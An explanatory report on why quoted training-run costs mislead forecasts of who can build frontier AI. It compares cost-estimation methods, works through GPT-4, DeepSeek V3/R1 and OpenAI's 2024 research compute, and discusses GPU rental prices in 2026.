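# Why the cost of one training run misleads forecasts of who can build frontier AI

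## What goes into a frontier model and how its cost is estimated

The training cost of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is, in principle, everything its developer spent to produce it, but the single figure that a company or newspaper gives is usually only the price of computing for the final training run, which directly produces the released model. The best-known example is the $5.6 million that the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave for a model in December 2024. Investors, researchers and governments use such figures to judge how many other organisations could build an equally capable model, and how soon. They care most about the frontier, the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given date.

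Frontier models are very large neural networks, and the best known of them power chatbots. Each network contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them. Training runs on accelerator chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) made by Nvidia. Researchers measure the amount of computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

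### From raw data to a released model

A developer first collects data. For a language model, this means text and code from the web, books and licensed archives, examples that people are paid to write, and synthetic data, which is text that another model has generated. Staff then filter the data and remove duplicates.

The next component is experiment runs, which are training runs whose models the developer does not release. Researchers train small models to compare designs, data mixtures and settings. Performance improves fairly predictably with model size and the amount of data, so a small-scale result helps them predict how the same recipe will perform at a hundred times the size. Some of these runs fail, and a few are large. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) also lists synthetic data generation among the uses of chips before the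 final run.

In the final run, the network processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. This stage, called pre-training, uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the network on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to favour whatever led to high scores. Evaluators test the result for ability and dangerous behaviour, and may send it back for more post-training.

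A quoted training cost always covers pre-training, but only some estimates include post-training. Denain and Wu include both in the final run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed academic study of the question, groups fine-tuning with experiments, failed attempts and evaluation, outside the final run. The choice made little difference when post-training was a small finishing step, but it matters for models that go through long reinforcement learning. Quoted costs almost never include data, salaries or experiment runs.

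It is hard for outsiders to establish how much computing the experiments take. Cottier and colleagues had four pieces of evidence. The smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 14% as much computing as the main run, which is a minimum because it leaves out failures and unpublished tests. For BLOOM, an open model from a large international collaboration, about 63% of the computing went to smaller models. The developers of Meta's OPT-175B put their total at roughly twice the largest run, and a study of Meta's AI infrastructure as a whole found half as much experimentation as training. From this, Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run, with a median of 2.2. The assumption is reasonable, but the evidence is thin, and none of the four cases was at the frontier in 2024.

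### Four prices for the same work

Estimators measure the computing in a training run in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. They price chip-hours in several ways, and the results can differ by a factor of twenty.

The simplest method is rental-equivalent cost, which multiplies chip-hours by a market rental price, even if the developer owns the chips. That price already includes electricity, networking and the cloud company's profit, so nothing else needs to be added.

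Amortised cost charges the run with part of the purchase price of hardware the developer owns. Cottier and colleagues base the charge on how fast chips lose value as better ones appear, a rate they set at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. On that rate a chip bought a year before training starts has kept about 72% of its price. The run then pays for the value lost while it lasts:

amortised cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

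Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware loses value (0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10). Suppose a developer buys a cluster for $100 million, starts training a year later and trains for 90 days. The cluster is worth $72 million when training starts, and the run's share of the hardware cost is a little under $6 million, not including electricity.

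Hardware purchase cost counts the whole $100 million, while amortised cost leaves out about $94 million of it. The amortised figure makes sense only for a developer with other profitable work for the chips. A company that buys a cluster to train one model and then has no use for it has paid the full price. Cottier and colleagues therefore recommend amortised cost for studying the economics of an established developer, and purchase cost for judging how high the barrier to entry is.

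Full development cost is everything spent on research computing, hardware, staff and data to produce the model. Nobody outside a company can measure it well, and companies seldom publish it.

### GPT-4 as a worked case

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, without disclosing the hardware or the amount of computation used. Cottier and colleagues estimated its cost on several bases. Two rows in the table are calculated from their results. The rental figure uses the average ratio they found between rental and amortised costs. The development figure is their hardware estimate divided by hardware's 47–64% share of development cost in the models they studied.

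| Basis | What it covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised, final run | Loss of hardware value, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Rental-equivalent, final run | Chip-hours at cloud prices | about $80 million |
| Amortised, all development | Hardware only, experiments included | $90 million |
| Development with staff | Hardware, electricity, research staff | about $140–190 million |
| Hardware purchase | The whole training cluster | $800 million |

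Any of these figures could defensibly be quoted as "the cost of GPT-4". But the top row understates the cost of entry by a factor of twenty for a developer that had to buy its own cluster.

Accelerator chips made up 44% of the cost of the final training run, on average, across the frontier models in the study. The rest of the servers made up 29%, the network linking them 17%, and electricity 9%. The study also estimated the total development cost of four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra). Research staff, including their company shares, accounted for 29–49% of that total, and energy for 2–6%. The staff figures are the least certain in the study. They are based on the list of contributors to each model, 284 people for GPT-4, and assume that a typical contributor gave a fifth of their working time at about $330,000 a year. The study left out the costs of data, data-centre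 buildings and interest on loans, all of which a newcomer has to pay.

The *Report on frontier model training* quotes a leaked projection of OpenAI's spending for 2022, with $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for everything else. These figures include other models, research that led to no product and the cost of serving users, so they don't measure the cost of GPT-4, but they do give an idea of the size of the organisation that built it.

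For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues gave the amortised cost a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. They could check their method against only two models whose developers had published costs. For OPT-175B, Meta's logbook implies $1.98 million (793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour), while the rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, the published grant implies about $1.2 million for the final run, between the rental estimate of $2 million and the amortised estimate of roughly $0.8–0.9 million. Neither method was clearly more accurate, and two small models are a weak test of a method applied to much bigger ones.

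These figures are now out of date. GPT-4 is no longer among the most expensive models to train. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which follows Epoch AI's amortised estimates up to July 2026, puts the most expensive known run at about $400 million, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. That is growth of about twofold a year, a little slower than the 2.4-fold trend from which Cottier and colleagues projected a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027, though the data cover only some models and one new estimate could close the gap. The larger change is in the estimated share of computing that goes to experiments. Denain and Wu put final runs at only about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, whereas the 2024 study assumed between a quarter and four-fifths. The two ratios are not quite comparable, because the newer one covers all the company's research that year and the older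 one covers the development of a single model. But the old multiplier now looks low for a company at the frontier.

### Estimating a run from its FLOP

For most models no one outside the developer knows the chip-hours, and estimators work them out from the amount of computation. Some developers publish the FLOP count. For others, analysts use a rule of thumb that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. The cost then follows:

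cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak is the speed on the chip's specification sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a run achieves, which is always well under 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the bracket is the work one chip does in an hour.

A hypothetical training run uses 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia's H800, a version of its H100 chip. Each H800 has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, one chip does about 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the run needs about 94 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $187 million.

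The $187 million estimate depends on uncertain inputs. Denain and Wu use ranges of 15–35% for pre-training utilisation and $1.50–$3.00 for the price. The most favourable pair of values (35% and $1.50) gives $120 million, and the least favourable (15% and $3.00) gives $560 million. Both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes at once. Denain and Wu treat the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a skewed distribution and draw from it 50,000 times. Applying their two distributions to the hypothetical run, assuming price and utilisation are independent, gives a median of about $260 million and an 80% interval of roughly $150–450 million. The $187 million estimate is therefore on the low side of what the same assumptions support.

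Two further choices, the number format and the utilisation assumed for reinforcement learning, can change the estimate as much as the price does. The same chip has a peak of 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP per second when it calculates with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and a run that used 8-bit numbers at 30% utilisation would cost $122 million. During reinforcement learning, the model spends most of its time generating attempts, which leaves much of a chip idle. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for this stage in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At 10%, a given number of FLOP costs three times what it does at 30%. An estimator who applies the pre-training rate to a FLOP count that combines pre-training and reinforcement learning will therefore underestimate the cost.

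### Estimating a run from its cluster

The other method skips the FLOP. If the developer, or a well-informed reporter, has disclosed how many chips ran and for how long, then

cost = number of chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

The hypothetical run above would occupy 40,000 chips for about 97 days, and this formula gives the same $187 million. It doesn't need a utilisation rate, because the hours already reflect how efficiently the chips worked. But the estimator has to assume that the whole cluster worked on this one model for the whole period. If some chips stood idle or ran something else, the estimate will be too high. A press report of a cluster's size may also describe what the company owned rather than what the run used.

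Analysts use the cluster method when a developer has disclosed its chip use and the FLOP method when it has not. Sometimes they can use both and compare the results, as with BLOOM. Its developers reported 1,161,261 chip-hours on a cluster of 384 Nvidia A100s, which works out at about 126 days of continuous running. They also reported a throughput of 150 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, 48% of the peak. Few frontier developers have disclosed as much. Cottier and colleagues found that they could establish total chip-hours more often, and more reliably, than the number of chips and the length of the run separately.

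### What a chip-hour cost in late 2026

GPU rental prices changed a lot in the year to December 2026, so the price is the input most likely to be out of date. One-year contracts for the H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. On the trading platform Ornn, the hourly price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, published on a Korean news site. The cloud company Nebius then raised its list price for H100s without a contract from $3.85 to $4.50 from 1 October, according to *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, published by the Chinese outlet 钛媒体.

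List prices overstate what people pay. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised rate was $3.53, though the two measures draw on different data and time windows (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Large customers pay even less. When Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes for their study, some were well below the public price. Rental rates also began falling late in the year. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in the weeks before the end of November.

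For an H100 rented in the autumn of 2026, about $2.75 an hour is a better central assumption than $2. It is still inside the range that Denain and Wu used in March, but close to the top. The hypothetical run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost $159 million at the contract price of October 2025 and $257 million at the transaction price a year later. Estimators also have to match the price to the chip. Ornn's September price for the newer B200 was $6.75, about twice the H100's, but a B200 does more work in an hour, so combining the H100's peak performance with the B200's price gives a meaningless number.

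The shortage also affected amortised cost. Cottier and colleagues' method depreciates a chip by about 28% a year, but the rent for an H100, which went on sale in 2022, rose in 2026. For a developer that already owned H100s, the hardware held its market value better than the formula predicts, so the true cost of training was, if anything, lower than the amortised estimate. A newcomer renting the same chips paid more than before. The two-to-one ratio of rental to amortised cost is an average from an earlier market, and there is no good reason to expect it to have held in 2026.

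### A fixed capability and a moving frontier

People who ask what it costs to build a frontier model may mean the cost today of matching a past model's capability, such as GPT-4's, or the cost of building a model at least equal to the best one available. If C(k, t) is the cost at date t of building a model with capability k, then C falls over time for a fixed k. But the frontier is a level of capability that rises over time, and the cost of reaching it has gone up.

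The fall is partly due to better hardware. Chips deliver about 38% more computing per dollar each year, so existing chips lose about 0.14 orders of magnitude in value a year. On that trend alone, the computation that went into GPT-4 in 2022 would cost about a quarter as much by late 2026, although chip rents in 2026 show that the trend can stall. Better methods mean that a given capability needs less computation than before, and this effect is probably larger than that of hardware. Developers that come later (followers) also save on experiments, because the leader has already shown what works.

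Cottier and colleagues estimate that the amortised cost of frontier runs rose about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2023. Training computation grew faster, by about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI, the research group to which most of that team belonged. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the hypothetical run above.

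Confusing the two questions leads to opposite errors. Someone who hears that a small laboratory matched last year's best model for a few million dollars may conclude that the frontier itself has become cheap. If the news is instead that the next frontier run will cost half a billion dollars, they may conclude that nobody else will have today's capabilities for years, even though the price of those capabilities is already falling. A forecast of who can build what needs to specify a capability and a date, because a cost quoted without them can support either conclusion.

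Building a model is also different from obtaining one. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model without paying for its training, and anyone with a payment card can use a closed model through its developer's website. Epoch AI found that the price of using a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. It also reported, in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. These figures matter far more than training cost for some questions, such as how many people could misuse a given capability, but they help little in judging who could build the next model or carry on if a supplier withdrew access.

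*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rents climbed during 2026 while the price of tokens, the unit in which developers charge for using a model, plunged. Phillips attributes the plunge to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Renting chips to train a strong model therefore cost more in November than in January, even though using one cost less.

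## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: the $5.6 million and $294,000 figures

DeepSeek began inside High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. High-Flyer spun it off in May 2023 and funded it without outside investors. DeepSeek released the language model V3 in December 2024 and R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Both models are open-weight. DeepSeek published V3's cost of $5.6 million at release and R1's cost of $294,000 eight months after release. Both figures are rental-equivalent costs. R1's cost is in addition to V3's, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's pre-trained network further.

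### Where the two numbers come from

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the V3 figure. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025) does the same for R1. In both cases, DeepSeek's researchers multiplied hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
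|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1: R1-Zero, a precursor model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1 total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Context extension is extra training that lets the model work with texts of up to 128,000 tokens. V3 trained on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would take about 57 days to run the GPU-hours in the V3 total. This is consistent with DeepSeek's figure of 3.7 days per trillion tokens, which gives 55 days for the 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training.

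Epoch AI checked the V3 figure in January 2025 and found it plausible. The six-FLOP rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 14.8 trillion tokens and 37 billion active parameters (the part of the network that processes any one token). DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, so the reported GPU-hours imply a utilisation of about 23%, well inside the range that Denain and Wu use. The rental price matters little, since the V3 run would cost $7.7 million even at the $2.75 an hour that an H100 rented for in autumn 2026.

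Some of this depends on DeepSeek's own account. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of DeepSeek's American competitors, took the $6 million figure at face value in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (29 January 2025). He pointed out, however, that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens used to train it.

The $294,000 figure for R1 covers reinforcement learning and the fine-tuning around it. DeepSeek's researchers took V3's pre-trained network and trained it by reinforcement learning alone, which produced R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers and a program checked them, for example by comparing a final number or running code against tests. The training then pushed the model towards the answers that had scored above the group's average. This took about 198 hours on 512 chips and raised the model's score on the 2024 edition of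 a hard American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so the researchers went back to V3's pre-trained network and built R1 from it, alternating fine-tuning on worked examples with more reinforcement learning. That took about 80 hours on the same 512 chips.

The $294,000 covers slightly more than a final run, because more than two-thirds of it paid for a precursor model. It excludes V3 itself, which cost 19 times as much. It also excludes tests on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters, which the researchers ran on older A100 chips, according to the supplement in the updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

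Before DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost, Epoch AI estimated it at about $1 million. DeepSeek had not published the number of answers per training step, so Epoch AI used a figure from the company's earlier work, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. The real setting was 32 questions with 16 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers over the whole of R1-Zero's training, roughly a hundredth of what Epoch AI had assumed. Epoch AI also assumed that the chips worked as efficiently as in pre-training. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as it had inferred, utilisation was only about 1%, and longer answers would raise that to a few per cent. The first error raised the estimate and the second lowered it, leaving it about three times too high. Correcting only the number of answers would have put R1-Zero's cost at around $10,000, when its chip time came to $202,000.

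### What the figures leave out

In the paragraph that introduces the V3 figure, DeepSeek says that the figure excludes "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments" on architectures, algorithms and data. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component to see how much it matters. DeepSeek did not say how large the excluded costs were.

The technical report mentions some of the earlier work. V3 took its two main design features from DeepSeek-V2, a 2024 model, and the engineers first tested 8-bit training on two smaller models with about a trillion tokens. The best-known outside estimate comes from the researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. He thought pre-training experiments had probably used two to four times the reported computation, or $11–22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Lambert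 had no data from DeepSeek. He based his estimate on the common practice of training thousands of small models before a large one, and on his own team's experience of fine-tuning about 1,000 models to settle on one recipe. Cottier and colleagues use a multiplier of 1.2 to 4 times the final run for all development, which gives $7–22 million. Both methods suggest that V3 cost in the low tens of millions of dollars in chip time, but both could be far off.

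Hardware is a larger item. DeepSeek priced V3 as if it had rented the chips, but DatacenterDynamics noted that the company did not rent the servers. Lambert puts the market price of an H100 at $30,000. If an H800 cost about the same, the chips in the V3 cluster were worth some $60 million. With the rest of the servers and the network added in the proportions that Cottier and colleagues found, the cluster would cost roughly $125 million. A newcomer that had to buy it would pay more than twenty times the quoted $5.6 million before training anything, but would still own the cluster afterwards.

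Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report and estimated that staff cost more than $10 million a year, although only the number of people, not their pay, is fairly well known.

Outsiders know less about the data than about any other item in DeepSeek's costs. DeepSeek described V3's pre-training text as ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added on purpose, but it has not published the data, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It has also given no price for collecting or filtering the text. The team removed about six million texts just to keep test questions out of the mathematics material. The researchers also acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned indirectly from a competitor at little cost, in a way that is close to distillation.

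### The $1.6 billion estimate

Critics most often contrast the $5.6 million with an estimate from SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million. They believed that the company had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more of the weaker H20s on order. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted exports.

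The $1.6 billion figure is an estimate of everything DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, had bought over several years. The two companies shared the chips and used them for trading and serving customers as well as for research, so only part of the total went to AI development, and a smaller part to V3. The $5.6 million figure does not cover all of DeepSeek's costs.

The estimate is also uncertain. Patel and colleagues refer readers to the firm's own model of chip shipments for the detail, which most outsiders cannot check. They were confident only that DeepSeek had spent "well higher than $500M" on hardware, a much weaker claim. Lambert cites another estimate equivalent to about 20,000 A100s. The types of chip are also in dispute. American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the export controls, while Nvidia said that the company had used lawfully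 acquired H800s, as CTV News reported. Amodei thought 50,000 chips would have cost about $1 billion, and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of the American laboratories. But he relied on the same reports, and added that nobody could be certain they were true.

Patel and colleagues took the absence of a compute figure from the first R1 paper as a sign that the true number was embarrassingly large. That inference has not held up well. DeepSeek later reported 147,000 chip-hours on 512 chips, which does not imply a huge cluster, though the figure is the company's own and leaves out experiments.

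Even so, the direction of the SemiAnalysis estimate is hard to doubt. If DeepSeek had only the 10,000 H800s, they would still supply 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and the whole V3 run used about 3% of that. Lambert, who also had to guess, put the company's yearly costs nearer $500 million than $5.5 million. In November 2026 DeepSeek closed a funding round of about 100 billion yuan, according to 虎嗅网's *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛* (2026).

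### January 2025

V3 attracted little public attention in December. A month later, after R1's release, investors sold technology shares and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. They feared that American companies would not need all the chips they were buying if a laboratory could reach the frontier for a few million dollars.

Some later accounts confused the two models. The NZ Herald, for example, reported that DeepSeek claimed to have trained R1 in under two months for $5.6 million, but that time and cost are V3's. Some commentators then drew conclusions about who could build such models. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that only companies with large budgets had been able to afford to train the best models, and that "DeepSeek changed that".

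Others objected straight away. Gavin Baker, an investor at the hedge fund Atreides Management, called the $6 million figure wildly misleading and quoted DeepSeek's own sentence about prior research, as Fortune (2025) reported on 27 January. Bank of America's analysts also used the word "misleading", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Anyone could have found the correction in the technical report a month before the shares fell.

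The same thing happened in September 2025 with the $294,000 figure. Reuters set it beside a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. That comparison makes R1 look at least 340 times cheaper, but Altman was talking about building models from scratch, and the $294,000 covers only the last stage of building one. He gave no breakdown, but his figure probably covered more than a final training run, since estimates of GPT-4's cost exceed $100 million only when they include staff or the whole cluster.

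A fairer comparison sets the combined cost of V3 and R1, $5.9 million, against about $80 million for GPT-4 at rental prices. DeepSeek trained a stronger model more than two years later for about one-fourteenth of the cost, a large drop but far smaller than a factor of 340.

Amodei projected in mid-2024 that training a new model could eventually cost more than $100 billion. *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water*, an article in the trade publication ITPro, described this projection as "completely shot down". But Amodei was projecting the future cost of frontier models, whereas R1 roughly matched o1, a model that OpenAI had already announced in September 2024.

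### Why the run was cheap

V3's final run was still cheap compared with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open-weight model before it. Llama took 30.8 million chip-hours on more than 16,000 chips, while V3 took 2.8 million on about an eighth as many and scored higher on most of the published tests. At $2 an hour, Llama's run would have cost about $62 million, compared with $5.6 million for V3. The hours are comparable because V3's H800 chips calculate as fast as Llama's H100s and differ mainly in having slower links to other chips.

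Most of the saving comes from V3's design, a mixture of experts. The network has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The rest are in blocks, called experts, that the token skips. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small router scores 256 experts for the token and sends it to the eight with the highest scores, and one more expert handles every token. Training computation depends on the parameters in use, so V3 needed about an eighteenth of what an ordinary network of its full size would have needed. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3, and it also took 11 times as many chip-hours to train. The match is partly luck, since the two runs differ in other ways, but it suggests that most of the gap came from the design.

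With this design, tokens tend to crowd onto a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. DeepSeek's engineers added a small correction to each expert's score and lowered the correction after any step in which that expert had been overloaded. Because the experts sit on different chips, a token's data also has to travel between them. This communication would have taken about as long as the computation, so the engineers rearranged the schedule to make the two overlap. Utilisation still reached only 23%. Epoch AI was mainly puzzled that the run had been so expensive for its size.

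The 8-bit arithmetic also saved chip time, but its rounding errors can build up over billions of multiplications. In one test on an H800, the error reached nearly 2%. The engineers reduced it by scaling the numbers in small blocks and by passing partial sums to more precise circuits at short intervals. In the trials on two smaller models, the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

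Compressed attention, the third technique that commentators credit, did less to reduce the training cost. Attention is the part of the network that lets each token draw on earlier ones, and a model in use has to keep a record of every earlier token in memory. V3 compresses that record and expands it when needed, which cuts the memory it takes up by about 93%, according to Patel and colleagues. The saving comes mainly when people use the finished model. In the technical report, DeepSeek's researchers credit compressed attention with making the model efficient to use and the mixture of experts with making it economical to train.

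Much of this was already familiar to specialists. Google had used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020, and the French company Mistral released a language model of this type in January 2024. For this reason, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute concluded in their *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) that V3's architecture was not a surprise. Leading American laboratories had also trained with 8-bit numbers for some time, according to Patel and colleagues. DeepSeek's achievement was to make these methods work together at a very large scale and to publish how it did so.

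### Amodei's case that V3 was on trend

Amodei accepted that V3 was a real engineering advance and argued that it was nonetheless the size of advance one should have expected. His argument has four steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model he used for comparison, cost "a few $10M's" to train. Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months before his essay, and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December.
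2. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls by about four times a year. A model as good as Sonnet should therefore have cost three to four times less by the time of V3.
3. V3 was worse than Sonnet, by an amount that he put at a factor of two in training cost.
4. The trend therefore predicts that V3 should cost about eight times less than Sonnet.

V3's $5.6 million cost matches that prediction if Sonnet cost $45 million. If Sonnet cost less, V3 was behind the trend, and Amodei judged it "on-trend at best and probably not even that". He said DeepSeek had produced a model close in performance to American models 7 to 10 months older, for a good deal less money, but not at the ratios people were quoting.

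The weak points are the second and third steps. The fourfold rate is Amodei's guess. The rate his team published in 2020 was 1.68 a year, which counted only better algorithms. The factor of two is his judgement of a competitor's product, and DeepSeek's published tests put V3 level with Sonnet on several measures. Without that factor, the trend predicts a saving of only about four times, and V3 saved more than that if Sonnet cost more than about $22 million. "A few" tens of millions could be above or below that figure. Amodei also had an interest in the answer, since his essay argued for stricter controls on chip exports to China. But his main point holds even if the inputs are off by a fair amount. V3's run was perhaps four to eight times cheaper than that of an American model of similar quality, and the trend alone accounts for much of the difference.

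Investors had missed his further conclusion that companies spend the savings from cheaper training on better models, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he predicted that several companies would soon make models of V3's quality very cheaply, while the same companies, probably including DeepSeek, would spend much more on stronger ones. The rise in chip rents in 2026 fits his view better than the one behind the January sell-off.

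In his account, R1 was less of an innovation than V3. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and early on, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for a huge improvement. Several companies could therefore produce good reasoning models for a while, provided they started from a strong pre-trained one. He expected this to end as everyone spent more.

That proviso matters when using DeepSeek's figures to judge who could follow. Lambert wrote that V3's cost could be taken at face value if DeepSeek had released its training data and code, because a follower could then repeat the run. DeepSeek published the weights and a detailed report, which spare a follower many of the experiments, but the follower must still assemble the data and write the software. Lambert expected that within a few years, matching V3's performance would really cost $5.5 million. R1 is different because its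 most expensive ingredient, V3's weights, is free to download, so a team that starts from them does not have to pay the $5.6 million that the $294,000 excludes. The team still needs the equivalent of 512 H800s for about twelve days, a large set of problems with checkable answers, and engineers who can keep reinforcement learning stable on a network of 671 billion parameters.

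## OpenAI: final runs as a tenth of research compute

Neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI has published a figure for its experiments, but journalists have obtained enough of OpenAI's financial documents for outsiders to attempt an estimate. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $480 million, or 9.6%, went to the final runs of the models it released.

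### How Epoch AI reached a tenth

The $5 billion is based on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. These listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute, amortised over "multiple years". OpenAI rented nearly all its computing, so these are cloud bills, not hardware purchases. Epoch AI guessed that the $1 billion was one year's share of $2 billion in spending, amortised over two years. It could not tell how OpenAI separated training from research, so it added the $2 billion to the $3 billion.

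To identify the models that the 2024 money had paid for, Epoch AI counted those OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025. It shifted the window one quarter later than the spending because a model usually comes out some months after its training.

GPT-4.5, a very large language model released in February 2025, was by far the most expensive of them. Epoch AI had better evidence about its training cluster than about its FLOP, so it estimated the cost by multiplying chips, days and price. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. It used a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated a range of FLOP and converted it to dollars.

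The right-hand column below is calculated from the geometric midpoint of each range, assuming 30% utilisation for the models estimated in FLOP.

| Model | Epoch AI's range | Cost at the middle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days | $390 million |
| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10^25 FLOP | $44 million |
| Sora Turbo (video) | 10^24–10^26 FLOP | $20 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10^24–10^25 FLOP | $6 million |
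| Reasoning models (o1, o3 and variants) | 1–30% of the computing for the models they build on | about $3 million |
| Updates of GPT-4o | 1–100% of GPT-4o's computing | about $4 million |

The column adds up to about $470 million, close to Epoch AI's total. GPT-4.5 makes up more than four-fifths of it, so the 9.6% depends mostly on that model's cost. If the three input ranges for GPT-4.5 run from the 10th to the 90th percentile and the inputs are independent, it cost between about $200 million and $750 million. That range alone would put the share of final runs between 6% and 17%.

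Final runs' share of research compute would have been under 2% if Epoch AI had counted only models released in calendar 2024, which would have excluded GPT-4.5. Including GPT-4.5 is right, because OpenAI trained it in 2024, but a ratio that depends this much on one release date is weak evidence about a typical year.

### What the rest of the money bought

Nobody outside OpenAI has a breakdown of the other $4.5 billion. Denain and Wu list scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models OpenAI never released as uses of the money, but don't estimate the spending on any of them.

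Developers need scaling experiments because a new design may help a small model but not a large one, and it is much cheaper to find that out before the final run. A test run with a hundredth of GPT-4.5's compute would cost about $4 million at the middle estimate, but a hundred of them would cost as much as GPT-4.5.

Other runs, often called derisking runs, rehearse the final one to expose faults in the software, the arithmetic and the links between chips before tens of thousands of chips depend on them. GPT-4.5 needed changes in these areas. *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the necessary computing "was not available as part of one cluster", so the team had to train across several. Epoch AI's chip count could therefore be too low, since it comes mainly from one site.

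Generating synthetic data involves no training, so it is hard to say what counts as part of a final run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) leaves open whether the cost of training a large model should count towards a smaller one that learns from its output.

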